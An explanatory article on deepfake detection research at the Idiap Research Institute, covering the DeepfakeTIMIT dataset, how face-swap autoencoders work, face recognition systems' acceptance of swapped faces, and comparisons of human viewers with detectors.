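# Deepfake detection research at the Idiap Research Institute and the DeepfakeTIMIT dataset

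## Idiap, face swapping and the making of DeepfakeTIMIT (2018)

DeepfakeTIMIT is a collection of short videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel of the Idiap Research Institute in Martigny, Switzerland, released it in December 2018 so that other researchers could build and test methods for detecting such videos. In 2018 "deepfake" mostly meant a face swap, though the word now covers any video, image or recording made or altered with deep learning. Public worry at the time centred on celebrities' faces in pornography and on political misinformation.

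*DeepFakes* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2018), the paper that came with the videos, tested whether face recognition systems would accept a swapped face as the real person. The two systems tested accepted more than 85% of the fakes. Korshunov and Marcel argued that if the systems rejected the fakes, nobody would need a separate deepfake detector. That is a fair point about a system that controls access to a bank account, but it is less convincing for someone watching a clip on social media, who has no stored record to compare the face with.

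### Idiap's earlier work on forged biometrics

Idiap has researched artificial intelligence since 1991 and has almost 200 employees, according to PXL Vision (2026), a Swiss identity-verification company that works with it. Marcel heads Idiap's Biometric Security and Privacy group. Biometric systems recognise people by a trait such as the face, a fingerprint or the voice. Marcel and Korshunov both came to deepfakes from the study of presentation attacks, in which someone shows the system's sensor a false trait, such as a printed photo or a replayed video. Most of the 2016 and 2017 entries in Idiap Research Institute's *Publications of Pavel Korshunov* are about attacks on voice recognition.

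In earlier work on faces, *Face Anti-spoofing Based on General Image Quality Assessment* (Galbally and Marcel, 2014) used 14 measures of image quality, computed from a single picture, to tell legitimate users from impostors. The idea is that a camera pointed at a photo or a screen records a slightly degraded face, even if a person sees nothing wrong. *Image Quality Assessment for Fake Biometric Detection* (2014) extended the approach to irises and fingerprints. The measures do not depend on how the forger made the false face, so Korshunov and Marcel could treat a deepfake as another presentation attack, a digital one. They combined the features of two earlier papers into a list of 129, including blurriness, specularity (glare) and signal-to-noise ratio.

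Korshunov and Marcel's other starting point was detecting false soundtracks. For *Speaker Inconsistency Detection in Tampered Video* (2018), they took genuine videos of people speaking and gave each one the audio of five other speakers in turn. Their detector measured 42 distances between points around the mouth, combined these with features of the speech, and passed the sequence to a neural network trained to detect mismatches. On VidTIMIT, the small video collection from which they later made DeepfakeTIMIT, the best version misclassified about a quarter of the samples from people who were not in the training data, compared with less than 1% of the training samples. They attributed the gap to overfitting caused by the small amount of data. They also wrote that such detectors now needed training and testing on videos with GAN-swapped faces, which DeepfakeTIMIT later provided.

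The lip-sync work was part of SAVI (*Spotting Audio-Visual Inconsistencies*), a project in which SRI International, an American research institute, worked with Idiap and the University of Amsterdam. Idiap's *Publications of project SAVI* also lists the DeepfakeTIMIT paper. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded both studies under the same contract. In the deepfake paper, Korshunov and Marcel also thank the Hasler Foundation's VERIFAKE project. However, Idiap's *Vulnerability assessment and detection of Deepfake videos* describes a Hasler-funded project with the same aims that started in August 2019, after the paper was written. Perhaps the foundation had approved the grant well before the project's formal start, or there were two grants.

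### How a face swap is made

The technique first appeared in autumn 2017 as a script for pornographic face swaps, and a small community soon turned it into a user-friendly program, FakeApp. No academic paper introduced the technique, but *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), a paper on detecting it, gives one of the clearest early accounts.

Face swapping uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. In the original version, a face of 64×64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, is reduced to 1,024 numbers. To swap two people, A and B, the forger collects many pictures of each and trains one decoder on A's faces and another on B's, with a single encoder for both. Because the encoder is shared, it tends to keep what the two people's pictures have in common, which is lighting,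 position and expression. Each decoder learns the details that distinguish its person's face. After training, the forger encodes a picture of A and decodes it with B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression and lighting.

The compression also causes the typical flaw in generated faces, which often look blurry because a short code loses fine detail. Afchar and colleagues found that lengthening the code does not help much, because it then carries over A's own features and the result starts to look like A again.

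*Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps before and after the autoencoder generates a face. Software first finds the face in each frame, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and uses them to rotate and scale the face to a standard position. After the autoencoder generates the new face, the software warps it back to the original position, trims it with a mask, and smooths the edge between the synthetic region and the real frame. Bad blending leaves visible seams and mismatched skin colour, or bits of the old face showing at the sides.

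Korshunov and Marcel used faceswap-GAN, an open-source descendant of the original script. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The generator tries to produce samples that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018, *In Ictu Oculi*).

### How face verification works, and how to count its mistakes

Face verification checks whether a face belongs to the claimed person. The system builds a record of that person from enrolment images or videos, then compares a new video, the probe, with that record. In both systems that Korshunov and Marcel tested, a neural network turns each face into a long list of numbers called a feature vector. The record is the average of the enrolment vectors, and the score is based on the cosine distance between that average and the probe's vector, which depends on the angle between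 them. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the probe.

Two kinds of mistake follow. For a threshold θ, the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR) are

FAR(θ) = impostor samples scoring θ or more ÷ all impostor samples

FRR(θ) = genuine samples scoring less than θ ÷ all genuine samples

In an invented example, five genuine probes score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69 and 0.52, and five impostors score 0.61, 0.48, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.21. With the threshold at 0.45, two impostors are accepted and no genuine users are rejected, so the FAR is 40% and the FRR is 0%. At 0.75, the FAR is 0% and the FRR is 40%. At 0.60, one impostor is accepted and one genuine user is rejected, so both rates are 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER). The EER is a convenient single number for comparing systems, but a bank would be unlikely to operate at the threshold where the two rates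 are equal.

Korshunov and Marcel enrolled each person with two original videos, used the other eight as genuine probes, and fixed the threshold at the EER of this untampered test. They then used the deepfakes as probes without changing the threshold. Suppose five deepfakes in the example score 0.82, 0.74, 0.68, 0.63 and 0.35. Four of them exceed the threshold of 0.60, so the FAR for deepfakes is 80%, even though the system accepts only 20% of ordinary impostors. A high FAR for deepfakes therefore doesn't mean that the system is inaccurate on untampered videos.

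The same rates apply to a deepfake detector, where a false acceptance is a fake that passes as genuine and a false rejection is a genuine video flagged as fake.

### What researchers could download in 2018

In 2018, researchers had few face-swapped videos on which to test a detector. The largest collection was *FaceForensics* (2018), with over 500,000 frames from 1,004 videos, which Niessner Lab offered from March of that year to people who filled in a form. Its forgeries came from Face2Face, an older method that fits a 3D model to a face and transfers expressions from one video to another, so the person in the target video keeps their own face but moves it differently. Korshunov and Marcel call these "non-Deepfake swapped faces". They are right that these are not deepfakes in the 2018 sense, but "swapped" is inaccurate because the person's identity does not change.

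Other groups had made or collected closer material but had not released the videos. Li and colleagues generated 49 deepfakes in the first half of 2018 to show that the people in them rarely blinked; Korshunov and Marcel note that these were not public. Another group had filmed face swaps with the phone app Snapchat and promised to release them, but had not done so by December. Afchar and colleagues wrote in September that they knew of no dataset of deepfake videos, so they collected 175 from the internet, each between two seconds and three minutes long. Making their own would have required days of training for every pair of faces. The download that Afchar and Nozick (2018) provide with the *MesoNet* code contains aligned face images, 8,000 of them forged, rather than the videos. The images are enough to train a detector that looks at single frames, but they cannot be used to check lips against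 speech.

In the body of their paper, Korshunov and Marcel describe DeepfakeTIMIT as the first publicly available database of videos with faces swapped by the open-source GAN-based method. This seems to be what they mean in the abstract, which calls it the first public set of deepfake videos generated from VidTIMIT, a very narrow claim if taken literally. The qualifications matter because there were earlier collections of manipulated faces and earlier sets of deepfakes assembled for research.

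DeepfakeTIMIT may not have been the first public set of deepfake videos. The *Celeb-DF* paper by Li and colleagues lists UADFV, which has 49 real YouTube videos and 49 fakes made with FakeApp, and dates its release to November 2018, a month before DeepfakeTIMIT. UADFV accompanies *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses* (2018), which describes a detector that looks for errors in the 3D orientation of the head. The number 49 matches the blinking study, so UADFV could well be the public release of the same fakes. If the November date is right, Idiap was first only with deepfakes made by a GAN, because FakeApp grew out of the original autoencoder script. The more useful difference is probably size, since UADFV has 49 fakes and DeepfakeTIMIT has several hundred, each with a known original and its sound.

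### Sixteen pairs of look-alikes

Idiap made DeepfakeTIMIT from videos in Sanderson's *VidTIMIT Audio-Video Dataset* (2001), in which 43 people each recite ten short sentences ("Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that"). They were filmed in an office with a broadcast-quality camera, over three sessions about a week apart. The frames measure 512×384 pixels. The speakers face the camera, nothing covers their mouths, and the light hardly changes. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey that still counts DeepfakeTIMIT among the standard datasets, describes that dataset's subjects as near-frontal and predominantly Caucasian.

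Korshunov and Marcel picked 16 pairs by hand from the 43 people, matching those with similar prominent features such as moustaches or hairstyles. They then swapped faces in both directions, so that all 32 people appear with someone else's face in all ten of their videos. A sensible forger would also choose look-alikes, since the swap replaces the face but not the hair or the rest of the head. However, this choice means the dataset cannot be used to test how well the method works on two people who look nothing like each other.

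The researchers kept the original audio, so each fake has the voice and words of the person originally filmed. A lip-sync detector can catch a fake only if the generated mouth fails to follow that speech. This is a much harder test than the one in their earlier study, which used audio from other recordings.

Every video exists in two versions.

| | Low quality (LQ) | High quality (HQ) |
|---|---|---|
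| Size of generated face | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
| Training frames per person | about 200, at 4 per second | about 400, at 8 per second |
| Training iterations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Training time on one Tesla P40 graphics card | about 4 hours | about 12 hours |
| Blending | mask from a face-segmentation network | alignment of facial landmarks |

Finally, they adjusted the new face to the lighting of the frame. The frame counts correspond to about 50 seconds of footage per person in both versions, which is roughly all the speech that VidTIMIT has of anyone. The HQ models were thus trained on more frames per second of the same recordings, and both models were trained on the videos they later altered. Korshunov and Marcel wanted to show that training and blending settings affect quality. Two combinations of settings are enough to show this, but not to identify which setting matters.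 If a detector does worse on HQ, the cause could be the resolution, the longer training or the blending.

Researchers have judged the quality of the fakes differently. Korshunov and Marcel write that the fakes mimic expressions, mouth movements and blinking effectively. Li and colleagues, who were introducing a rival dataset, placed DeepfakeTIMIT in a "first generation" with visible flaws. They also measured how closely the head in each fake frame resembled the head in the original. LQ and HQ both scored 0.80 out of 1, the lowest of all the sets compared, while their own dataset scored 0.92. The measure is rough, because the score also drops when a swap successfully changes the identity, and it does not distinguish LQ from HQ.

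Korshunov and Marcel also give inconsistent video counts. They report 320 videos per version, ten for each of 32 people, but twice give the total for the two versions as 620 instead of 640. The same total appears on Idiap Research Institute's *DeepfakeTIMIT* page and in its *DeepfakeTIMIT* (2018) record on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Li and colleagues and the 2026 survey both count 640. Another survey, *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), gives 620 but also lists 20 videos for each of the 32 subjects, which makes 640. None of these sources mentions 20 missing files, so 640 is almost certainly correct.

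DeepfakeTIMIT is openly available on Zenodo, in a record dated 14 December 2018, and the videos can be downloaded directly (226.6 MB). Idiap asks anyone who publishes work based on them to cite both its own paper and the one behind VidTIMIT. VidTIMIT's licence permits distribution and research use as long as the copyright notice stays intact. By contrast, Idiap restricts access to *DF-Mobio* (2021), its later and much larger set of deepfakes.

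## What the 2018 tests showed about face recognition and detection

### Two recognition systems against 320 fakes

Korshunov and Marcel used two face recognition networks that other groups had trained and published, VGG and FaceNet, to test whether a swapped face passes as the real person. VGG is 98.95% accurate and FaceNet 99.63% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard photo collection. The researchers took the feature vectors from a late layer of each network (fc7 in VGG, the bottleneck layer in FaceNet).

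Both systems made almost no errors on the original videos, with an EER of 0.03% for VGG and 0.00% for FaceNet. The test had 256 genuine probes, eight for each of the 32 people. Rejecting even one probe would give an FRR of 0.39%, so VGG's 0.03% probably comes from a few accepted impostors and no rejected users.

With the thresholds unchanged, the researchers presumably compared each deepfake with the record of the person whose face the software had pasted in, although they do not spell this out. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 320:

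| System | Low-quality (LQ) fakes accepted | High-quality (HQ) fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 88.75% (284) | 85.62% (274) |
| FaceNet | 94.38% (302) | 95.00% (304) |

VGG accepted ten fewer HQ fakes than low-quality ones, although the HQ fakes had double the resolution and came from models trained for longer. DeepfakeTIMIT has ten fakes per person in each version, so one face that came out worse in HQ could explain the whole drop. A swap can also look more real without looking more like the intended person. In *DiffSwap++* (2025), the recognition model CosFace searched for the closest match to each swapped face and found the right person for 96.80% of the swaps made with the paper's new method. Two rival methods scored 98.20% and 98.02%, although their images were less realistic.

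FaceNet is the more accurate system, yet it accepted more of the fakes. Korshunov and Marcel note that this agrees with an earlier study of presentation attacks, which Marcel co-wrote. They don't offer a reason, but one guess is that a good recognition network is less affected by blur, lighting and expression, which face swaps tend to get wrong. If so, better face recognition is unlikely to make deepfake detectors unnecessary. A system that only checks whose face is shown would correctly match a perfect swap to the victim.

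In their conclusion, the researchers mistakenly write that the systems fail "with up to 95.00% equal error rate". The 95% figure is the false acceptance rate for deepfakes at a threshold where FaceNet made no errors on the original videos. An equal error rate of 95% would mean that the system also rejected 95% of genuine users.

The exact figure of 95% depends on a choice of threshold that the original videos could not settle. When the EER is exactly zero, the lowest genuine score is above the highest impostor score, and every threshold between them gives the same perfect result on original videos. A threshold near the top of that range might have stopped more fakes without rejecting any genuine probes, but Korshunov and Marcel do not say where in the range theirs was. A higher threshold probably wouldn't have solved the problem of fakes being accepted, since a later version of the paper,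 *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2019), describes a considerable overlap between the scores of fakes and those of genuine videos.

### Which detectors caught the fakes

Korshunov and Marcel next tried four ways of detecting the fakes directly. They trained each detector on some of the people and tested it on others. Besides the equal error rate (EER), they reported the share of genuine videos a detector flags as fake when its threshold lets 10% of the fakes through.

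| Detector | Fakes | EER | Genuine videos flagged when 10% of fakes pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip-sync network | LQ | 41.8% | 81.67% |
| Raw pixels, linear discriminant analysis | LQ | 39.48% | 78.10% |
| Quality measures, linear discriminant analysis | LQ | 20.52% | 66.67% |
| Quality measures, support vector machine | LQ | 3.33% | 0.95% |
| Quality measures, support vector machine | HQ | 8.97% | 9.05% |

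Guessing would give an EER of 50%, so the first two detectors were not much use.

The researchers attribute the lip-sync detector's failure to GANs generating expressions well enough to match the speech. That is plausible, since a swap copies the original speaker's mouth movements frame by frame. However, the detector had already made many errors on the easier task in Korshunov and Marcel's earlier study. It also measures only distances between mouth landmarks, so it cannot detect smeared teeth or blurred lips. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the fakes' mouths move, and even weaker evidence about audio-visual detection in general.

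Later detectors that combine sound and picture did much better on the same dataset. The review *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) lists two with accuracies of 96% and 97% on the LQ videos. Because these detectors also use the picture, their success may owe little to the sound. Idiap's follow-up, *Tampered Speaker Inconsistency Detection with Phonetically Aware Audio-visual Features* (Korshunov, Halstead and colleagues, 2019), changed how the detector represents speech but still dealt with replaced audio rather than swapped faces.

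The 129 quality measures, which describe the condition of the picture rather than who is in it, worked best. Some compare the picture with a smoothed copy of itself. Smoothing removes much more detail from a sharp face than from a blurry one, so a small difference may indicate a fake. Others estimate noise, glare or the balance between fine and coarse detail. A generated face of 64×64 pixels, stretched to fit a larger video frame, should score differently from a filmed face on several of these measures. A 128×128 face needs less stretching, which is consistent with the higher error on HQ. But Korshunov and Marcel do not report which measures mattered, and they tested only this detector on HQ.

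The same measures gave an EER of 20.52% with linear discriminant analysis, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, and 3.33% with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Other differences between the two tests may matter more than the choice of classifier. Before the discriminant analysis, the researchers compressed the measures to just two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Those directions are not necessarily the ones that separate fakes from real videos. The researchers mention no such compression for the support vector machine, and they averaged its scores over 20 frames per video.

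They do not give the size of the test set either, but all five EERs fit a set of 210 genuine videos and 180 fakes, if each EER is the average of the two error rates at the point where they are closest. The genuine count also matches the VidTIMIT test set in Korshunov and Marcel's lip-sync study. If these counts are right, the best detector missed 6 fakes and flagged 7 genuine videos on LQ, and missed 16 and flagged 19 on HQ. It therefore misclassified 22 more videos on HQ than on LQ, possibly from only a few people.

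When deepfakes are rare, most of the videos flagged by a detector with an EER of 8.97% can be genuine. If a website screened 10,000 videos, 100 of them deepfakes, and the detector misclassified 8.97% of both the fake and the genuine videos, it would catch about 91 fakes but also flag about 888 of the 9,900 genuine videos. Fewer than one in ten flagged videos would be a deepfake. Moving the threshold can help. If the fakes were all like the LQ ones, a threshold that missed 10% of them would catch 90 and flag only about 94 genuine videos, so roughly half the flagged videos would be deepfakes.

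Even these figures are probably optimistic, because Korshunov and Marcel chose the thresholds using the same test videos on which they measured the error rates. Researchers normally choose a threshold on a separate development set, but Korshunov and Marcel had too few videos for a third set. A website's operators couldn't choose a threshold this way, because they have to set it before they know which videos are fake.

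### The 2019 versions

Two versions of the paper went to conferences in 2019 with the same numbers. The first was for the International Conference on Biometrics in June, and the abstract in Idiap's record of it no longer mentions the lip-sync test. The second, on "deep morphing", was for a conference on biometrics for borders. Frontex, the EU's border agency, held that conference in Warsaw, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems can be vulnerable to deep morphing researchers say*.

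There, Korshunov and Marcel describe each fake as a "deep morph" of two people, because the network trains on both faces. They also leave out the lip-sync result and repeat the error about a 95% EER. The new name links the work to an older concern at borders that a photo blended from two faces may match both people, so that they could share a passport. The researchers don't show whether DeepfakeTIMIT's fakes have this property, since they give only one acceptance rate per system and quality level. To show it, they would have needed to compare each fake with the records of both people and count how often both matched.

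### How far the recognition result extends

It is hard to dispute that these two face recognition systems are vulnerable to these videos. However, the experiment was small and favored the forger in several ways, and Korshunov and Marcel discuss little of this beyond the size of the dataset.

The ten fakes of each person share a face, a room and a trained model, so the 320 fakes are not independent trials. With only 32 people, the difference between VGG's 85% and FaceNet's 95% should not be given much weight. Both systems were still vulnerable. FaceNet rejected 16 HQ fakes, so it could have rejected all ten fakes of at most one person. A forger who could try all ten videos would therefore have got past it as at least 31 of the 32 people. VGG rejected 46, so the forger would have got past it as at least 28.

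The researchers paired people who already looked alike, but this resemblance alone did not fool FaceNet. Its EER on the original videos was zero, and the impostors in that test presumably included each person's look-alike. The resemblance may still have made the swaps more convincing.

A bigger concern is that the swapping models probably trained on the two enrolment videos, since they used nearly all the footage of each person. A real forger would more likely have holiday photos and social media clips than the recordings a bank used to enrol a customer.

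### Newer systems and other swapping tools

Later tests suggest that the problem extends beyond look-alikes and the systems used in 2018. In *FaceSwapGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used two newer methods, FaceShifter and SimSwap, to put 100 people's faces onto ten randomly chosen pictures of others, producing 1,000 images with each method. The recognition model ArcFace matched 96.2% of FaceShifter's images and 93.9% of SimSwap's to the person whose face had been inserted. CosFace matched 87.2% and 81.3%, and FaceNet matched more than 99% of both sets. Three commercial services, from Baidu, Tencent and Face++, matched between 91.6% and 99.9%.

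These swaps needed one photo of the victim rather than hours of training on a pair of people. However, Wang and colleagues compared each fake with the same photo that supplied the face, which is even more favourable to the forger than Idiap's set-up. Both methods also use a recognition-style network to extract the victim's identity and carry it into the new picture, so it isn't surprising that other recognition networks find it there. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to block this step by slightly altering photos before people post them. The more effective of two versions of the alteration reduced the match rates to 8% or less. *ID-Eraser* (2026) takes a similar approach and also reports much lower similarity scores from Baidu and Tencent. This kind of protection doesn't help with photos that are already online.

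Results also vary a great deal with the swapping tool. Fernando and colleagues tested SimSwap and an older method, FSGAN, against five recognition models. At their strictest threshold, where a model accepts one ordinary impostor in 10,000, the share of fakes accepted was:

| Recognition model | SimSwap | FSGAN |
|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 100% | 83% |
| FaceNet | 85% | 8% |
| MobileFace | 100% | 95% |
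| IR152 | 98% | 23% |
| DeepFace | 83% | 10% |

FaceNet accepts 8% of FSGAN swaps at a strict threshold, but 58% if the threshold allows one impostor in 100. For SimSwap, the same change raises the rate only from 85% to 97%. A strict threshold therefore helps against mediocre swaps but is a poor defence against good ones. Idiap tested one program at one threshold per system, so its rates of 85% to 95% cannot be generalised to all deepfakes. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that many of the 17 face-swapping tools it analysed were imperfect, but some could impersonate a person live well enough to undermine remote identity checks.

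### Adding a liveness check

The 2018 experiment fed finished videos directly into the recognition systems. A bank that checks customers remotely may also ask them to turn their head or smile, to confirm that a live person is at the camera. A recorded deepfake cannot respond to a random request, but software that swaps faces in real time can follow the forger's movements.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested such a check in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. In 72 of the sessions, the volunteers used DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion to pose as someone else in real time, and sent the result through a virtual camera, software that presents any video as a webcam feed. The system prompted users to make random gestures and ran deepfake detectors at the same time. It accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). The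 researchers discarded sessions that timed out, so these rates cover only completed ones.

The gestures helped mainly by exposing flaws in the swap. When the volunteers sat still, one detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 87.8%, which is the chance that it ranks a random genuine session as more genuine than a random fake. Its AUC rose to 98.8% when averaged over the gestures. But some gestures did not help, and covering part of the face with a hand lowered the detector's AUC against FaceFusion from 91.0% to 84.0%. Firc and colleagues suspect this is because they had switched on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, although they did not repeat the test without it. Gestures also took about a second longer to complete in attacks than in genuine sessions, partly because the software needs time to generate each frame, so a faster computer might reduce the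 delay.

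## Human viewers against algorithms, and what Idiap told the public (2020 to 2021)

The DeepfakeTIMIT paper had called for testing deepfakes on human viewers. In *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel (2020) showed 120 videos to people at Idiap and ran detectors on the same videos. They knew of only one earlier test of human viewers, which used 60 still images. People recognised almost 80% of the fakes in that test.

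### The viewing test

The videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest worth over $10 million that Facebook launched and the website Kaggle hosted. Its dataset has more than 100,000 videos, about 80% of them fakes, ranging from obvious to very realistic. Korshunov and Marcel looked through many of the fakes and picked 60, with 12 in each of five grades from "very easy" to "very difficult", based on how easily they could spot the flaws. They then added the 60 corresponding originals.

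Facebook's licence did not allow Idiap to show the videos outside the institute, so all 60 viewers were Idiap PhD students, scientists, managers or administrative staff. They first saw a few examples of real and fake videos. Each then judged a random batch of 40, with the face enlarged beside the full picture because detectors also work on cropped faces. For each video, they could answer that the face was real, that it was fake, or "I do not know". They spent about 25 seconds on each ten-second video.

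To find people who weren't paying attention, the researchers asked very easy questions about the video just shown. According to the report, they discarded five people's answers, which left an average of 18.66 answers per video. The slides for the conference version, *Subjective and objective evaluation of deepfake videos* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2021), mention two unreliable people and 57 viewers. At 40 videos each, 18.66 answers per video would mean 56 viewers, a difference too small to affect the results.

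### What the viewers caught

The viewers judged the originals correctly in 82.2% of answers. They recognised 71.1% of the "easy" fakes but only 24.5% of the "very difficult" ones, and seldom answered "I do not know". Results for the five grades differed by far more than chance would explain, although those for the three middle grades overlapped.

Korshunov and Marcel summarise this by saying that good deepfakes confuse people in 75.5% of cases. That figure is 100% minus 24.5%, so it counts "I do not know" answers as well as wrong ones. It comes from 12 videos that the researchers chose because they found the flaws hard to see. They conclude that deepfakes were already realistic enough to confuse most of the public. The test supports this for the best fakes in the dataset, but it doesn't show how common such fakes were, even among Facebook's own videos.

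Viewers would label a perfect fake as fake about as often as they mislabel a genuine video, which here was at most 17.8% of the time. The 24.5% detection rate for the hardest fakes should be compared with that figure, not with the 50% expected from guessing, so these fakes were close to indistinguishable from originals.

The viewers also knew they were looking for fakes. Korshunov and Marcel expected far fewer people to notice a good one on social media, and *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives some support for this. Its survey participants, who had no warning, were 51% accurate, compared with 66% for warned viewers in an experiment by Groh and colleagues. The two groups watched different videos, so the warning may not explain the whole gap.

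### Four detectors on the same videos

For the algorithms, Korshunov and Marcel used Xception and EfficientNet-B4, two image-recognition networks that researchers often adapt to detect fakes. They trained each network once on Google's part of FaceForensics++, the successor to FaceForensics, and once on Celeb-DF. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC).

| | AUC on test videos from the training dataset | AUC on the 120 Facebook videos |
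|---|---|---|
| Xception, trained on Google's videos | 100% | 72.69% |
| EfficientNet-B4, trained on Google's videos | 99.99% | 73.97% |
| Xception, trained on Celeb-DF | 100% | 73.36% |
| EfficientNet-B4, trained on Celeb-DF | 100% | 70.71% |
| Human viewers | – | 87.47% |

The detectors' scores were near-perfect on familiar data but fell by 26 to 29 points on Facebook's videos, which none of them had been trained on. The comparison is therefore between people and detectors that failed to generalize beyond their training data.

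The researchers also broke the results down by grade of difficulty, setting each detector's threshold so that it accepted as real 10% of the fakes in development data from its own training dataset. All four did worst on the fakes that people found easy to spot, while some caught many of the difficult ones. Korshunov and Marcel write both that the detectors struggled most with the obvious fakes and that their accuracy had no correlation with a fake's appearance. These claims are not quite consistent, since the first describes an inverse relationship. The second is safer, because with 12 videos per grade, a single video changes a detector's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

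Part of the contrast comes from the study's design. The researchers graded the videos by eye, so other people's results naturally followed the grades. If they had sorted the fakes by a detector's score instead, the human results might have looked erratic. The detectors' failures on crude fakes still matter to anyone who plans to use a detector. The detectors may have relied on fine traces left by particular swapping programs, which a crude fake from another program may lack.

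If people and detectors make different mistakes, combining their judgments should improve accuracy. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 66% to 73% when they saw a leading detector's estimate and could change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* gives the detector's own accuracy as 65%, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts the challenge's winning model at 78% on the experiment's 54 videos. The 65% figure probably comes from a wider set of videos. If 78% is the right comparison, people would have been more accurate if they had always used the detector's answer.

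### A crowd or a single viewer

The 87.47% for human viewers probably reflects their pooled judgment rather than what a typical viewer would score. Korshunov and Marcel scored each video by its share of correct answers, then drew one curve for all viewers. They don't describe the calculation in full, but the curve seems to combine about 19 opinions per video, so the study compares a group of viewers with single detectors.

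Pooling viewers' answers can make them much more accurate. If 19 people each judged a video correctly 65% of the time, independently of each other, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. Real viewers gain less because they tend to be fooled by the same videos, but they can still gain a lot. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested people on genuine and synthetic speech. The AUC was 73.83% for individual answers and 95.51% when they averaged the answers for each clip.

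The best check on Idiap's figure comes from Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026). In *Is this real?*, they showed 1,901 students 70 videos from the same Facebook dataset and calculated an AUC for each student. The average was 67%, slightly below all four of Idiap's detectors, though on different videos. Individual students ranged from 35% to 98%. The students judged an ordinary selection of videos, whereas a fifth of Idiap's fakes were "very easy".

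Even so, the students did better than the detectors in their study. They were 63% accurate, compared with 49% for a version of Xception that had not been trained on this dataset. It flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the genuine videos, so it was of little use at that threshold. On still images of faces, however, the best detector was 97% accurate and people were 49% accurate. Idiap's study is therefore good evidence that a crowd could beat these detectors on these videos, but the results are too close to show whether a single viewer could.

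*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also reports that humans consistently outperform detectors. In the study, 271 people each rated 20 clips from a pool of 320, giving about 17 ratings per clip. The human AUC was 93.10%, against 68.43% for Xception and 64.24% for EfficientNet-B4. Like Idiap, the researchers averaged the ratings for each clip, so the human AUC measures the combined judgment of a group rather than the performance of a single viewer.

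### When the detectors know the dataset

The result reverses when the detectors have trained on the dataset the test videos come from. In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) asked 110 people to judge 40 videos from FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of celebrity clips in which the face, the voice or both may be fake. People were 65.64% accurate over two rounds, while five detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5%.

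Participants learned the right answer after each video, and in the second round they saw the same 40 videos again. Their accuracy rose from 63.30% in the first round to 67.98% in the second. Hashmi and colleagues treat this as evidence that training works, but some participants may have remembered the answers. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) uses the first-round accuracy when it compares people with these detectors, which is fairer.

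All five detectors had trained on other videos from FakeAVCeleb, and one result suggests that at least one of them had learned something peculiar to that dataset. LipForensics analyses only the picture, and Hashmi and colleagues note that it cannot detect a false soundtrack. Four of the 20 fakes had genuine pictures and false sound. Yet the published scores imply that LipForensics flagged 19 of the 20, including at least three of those four. Perhaps the dataset's makers had processed those files in a way that left a trace. A detector that depended on such a trace would do much worse on videos from other sources.

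Korshunov and Marcel's comparison is compatible with Hashmi's because a detector can easily outperform people on material like its training data and still do worse than them on unfamiliar material. Videos on social media are rarely labelled with the program that made them, so Idiap's setting is closer to the problem of checking such videos.

### People and detectors on the fakes of 2026

Newer videos are hard for both people and algorithms. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made of silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. Seven current video generators made the fakes, producing the entire scene. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of these fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. On Celeb-DF++, a set of face swaps and animated faces, the same people caught 74.5% of the fakes and did equally well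 on the real clips.

Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ had AUCs between 44.0% and 69.7% on the new videos. Shykula and colleagues also give results for each generator, which can be used to recheck Idiap's claim that people and detectors find different fakes difficult. The right-hand column below shows the average of the nine detectors.

| Generator and its starting material | Fakes that people caught | Average detector AUC |
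|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, image | 25.2% | 72.0% |
| Wan 2.2, image | 33.6% | 67.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text | 42.7% | 74.4% |
| LTX 2.3, text | 45.4% | 52.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, image | 46.0% | 50.9% |
| Veo 3.1, text | 47.5% | 40.5% |
| Wan 2.2, text | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| Kling 3.0, text | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| Wan 2.6, text | 75.2% | 65.1% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0, text | 76.5% | 37.5% |

The results at the extremes look like Idiap's finding. People caught the most fakes from Grok Imagine, where the detectors did worse than guessing, and the fewest from LTX 2.3 with a starting image, where the detectors did fairly well. But Wan 2.6 was easy for people and not especially hard for the detectors. The correlation between the columns is about −0.5, which is weak evidence with only ten rows. The results do support Korshunov and Marcel's advice not to assume that a detector will catch the fakes a person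 would.

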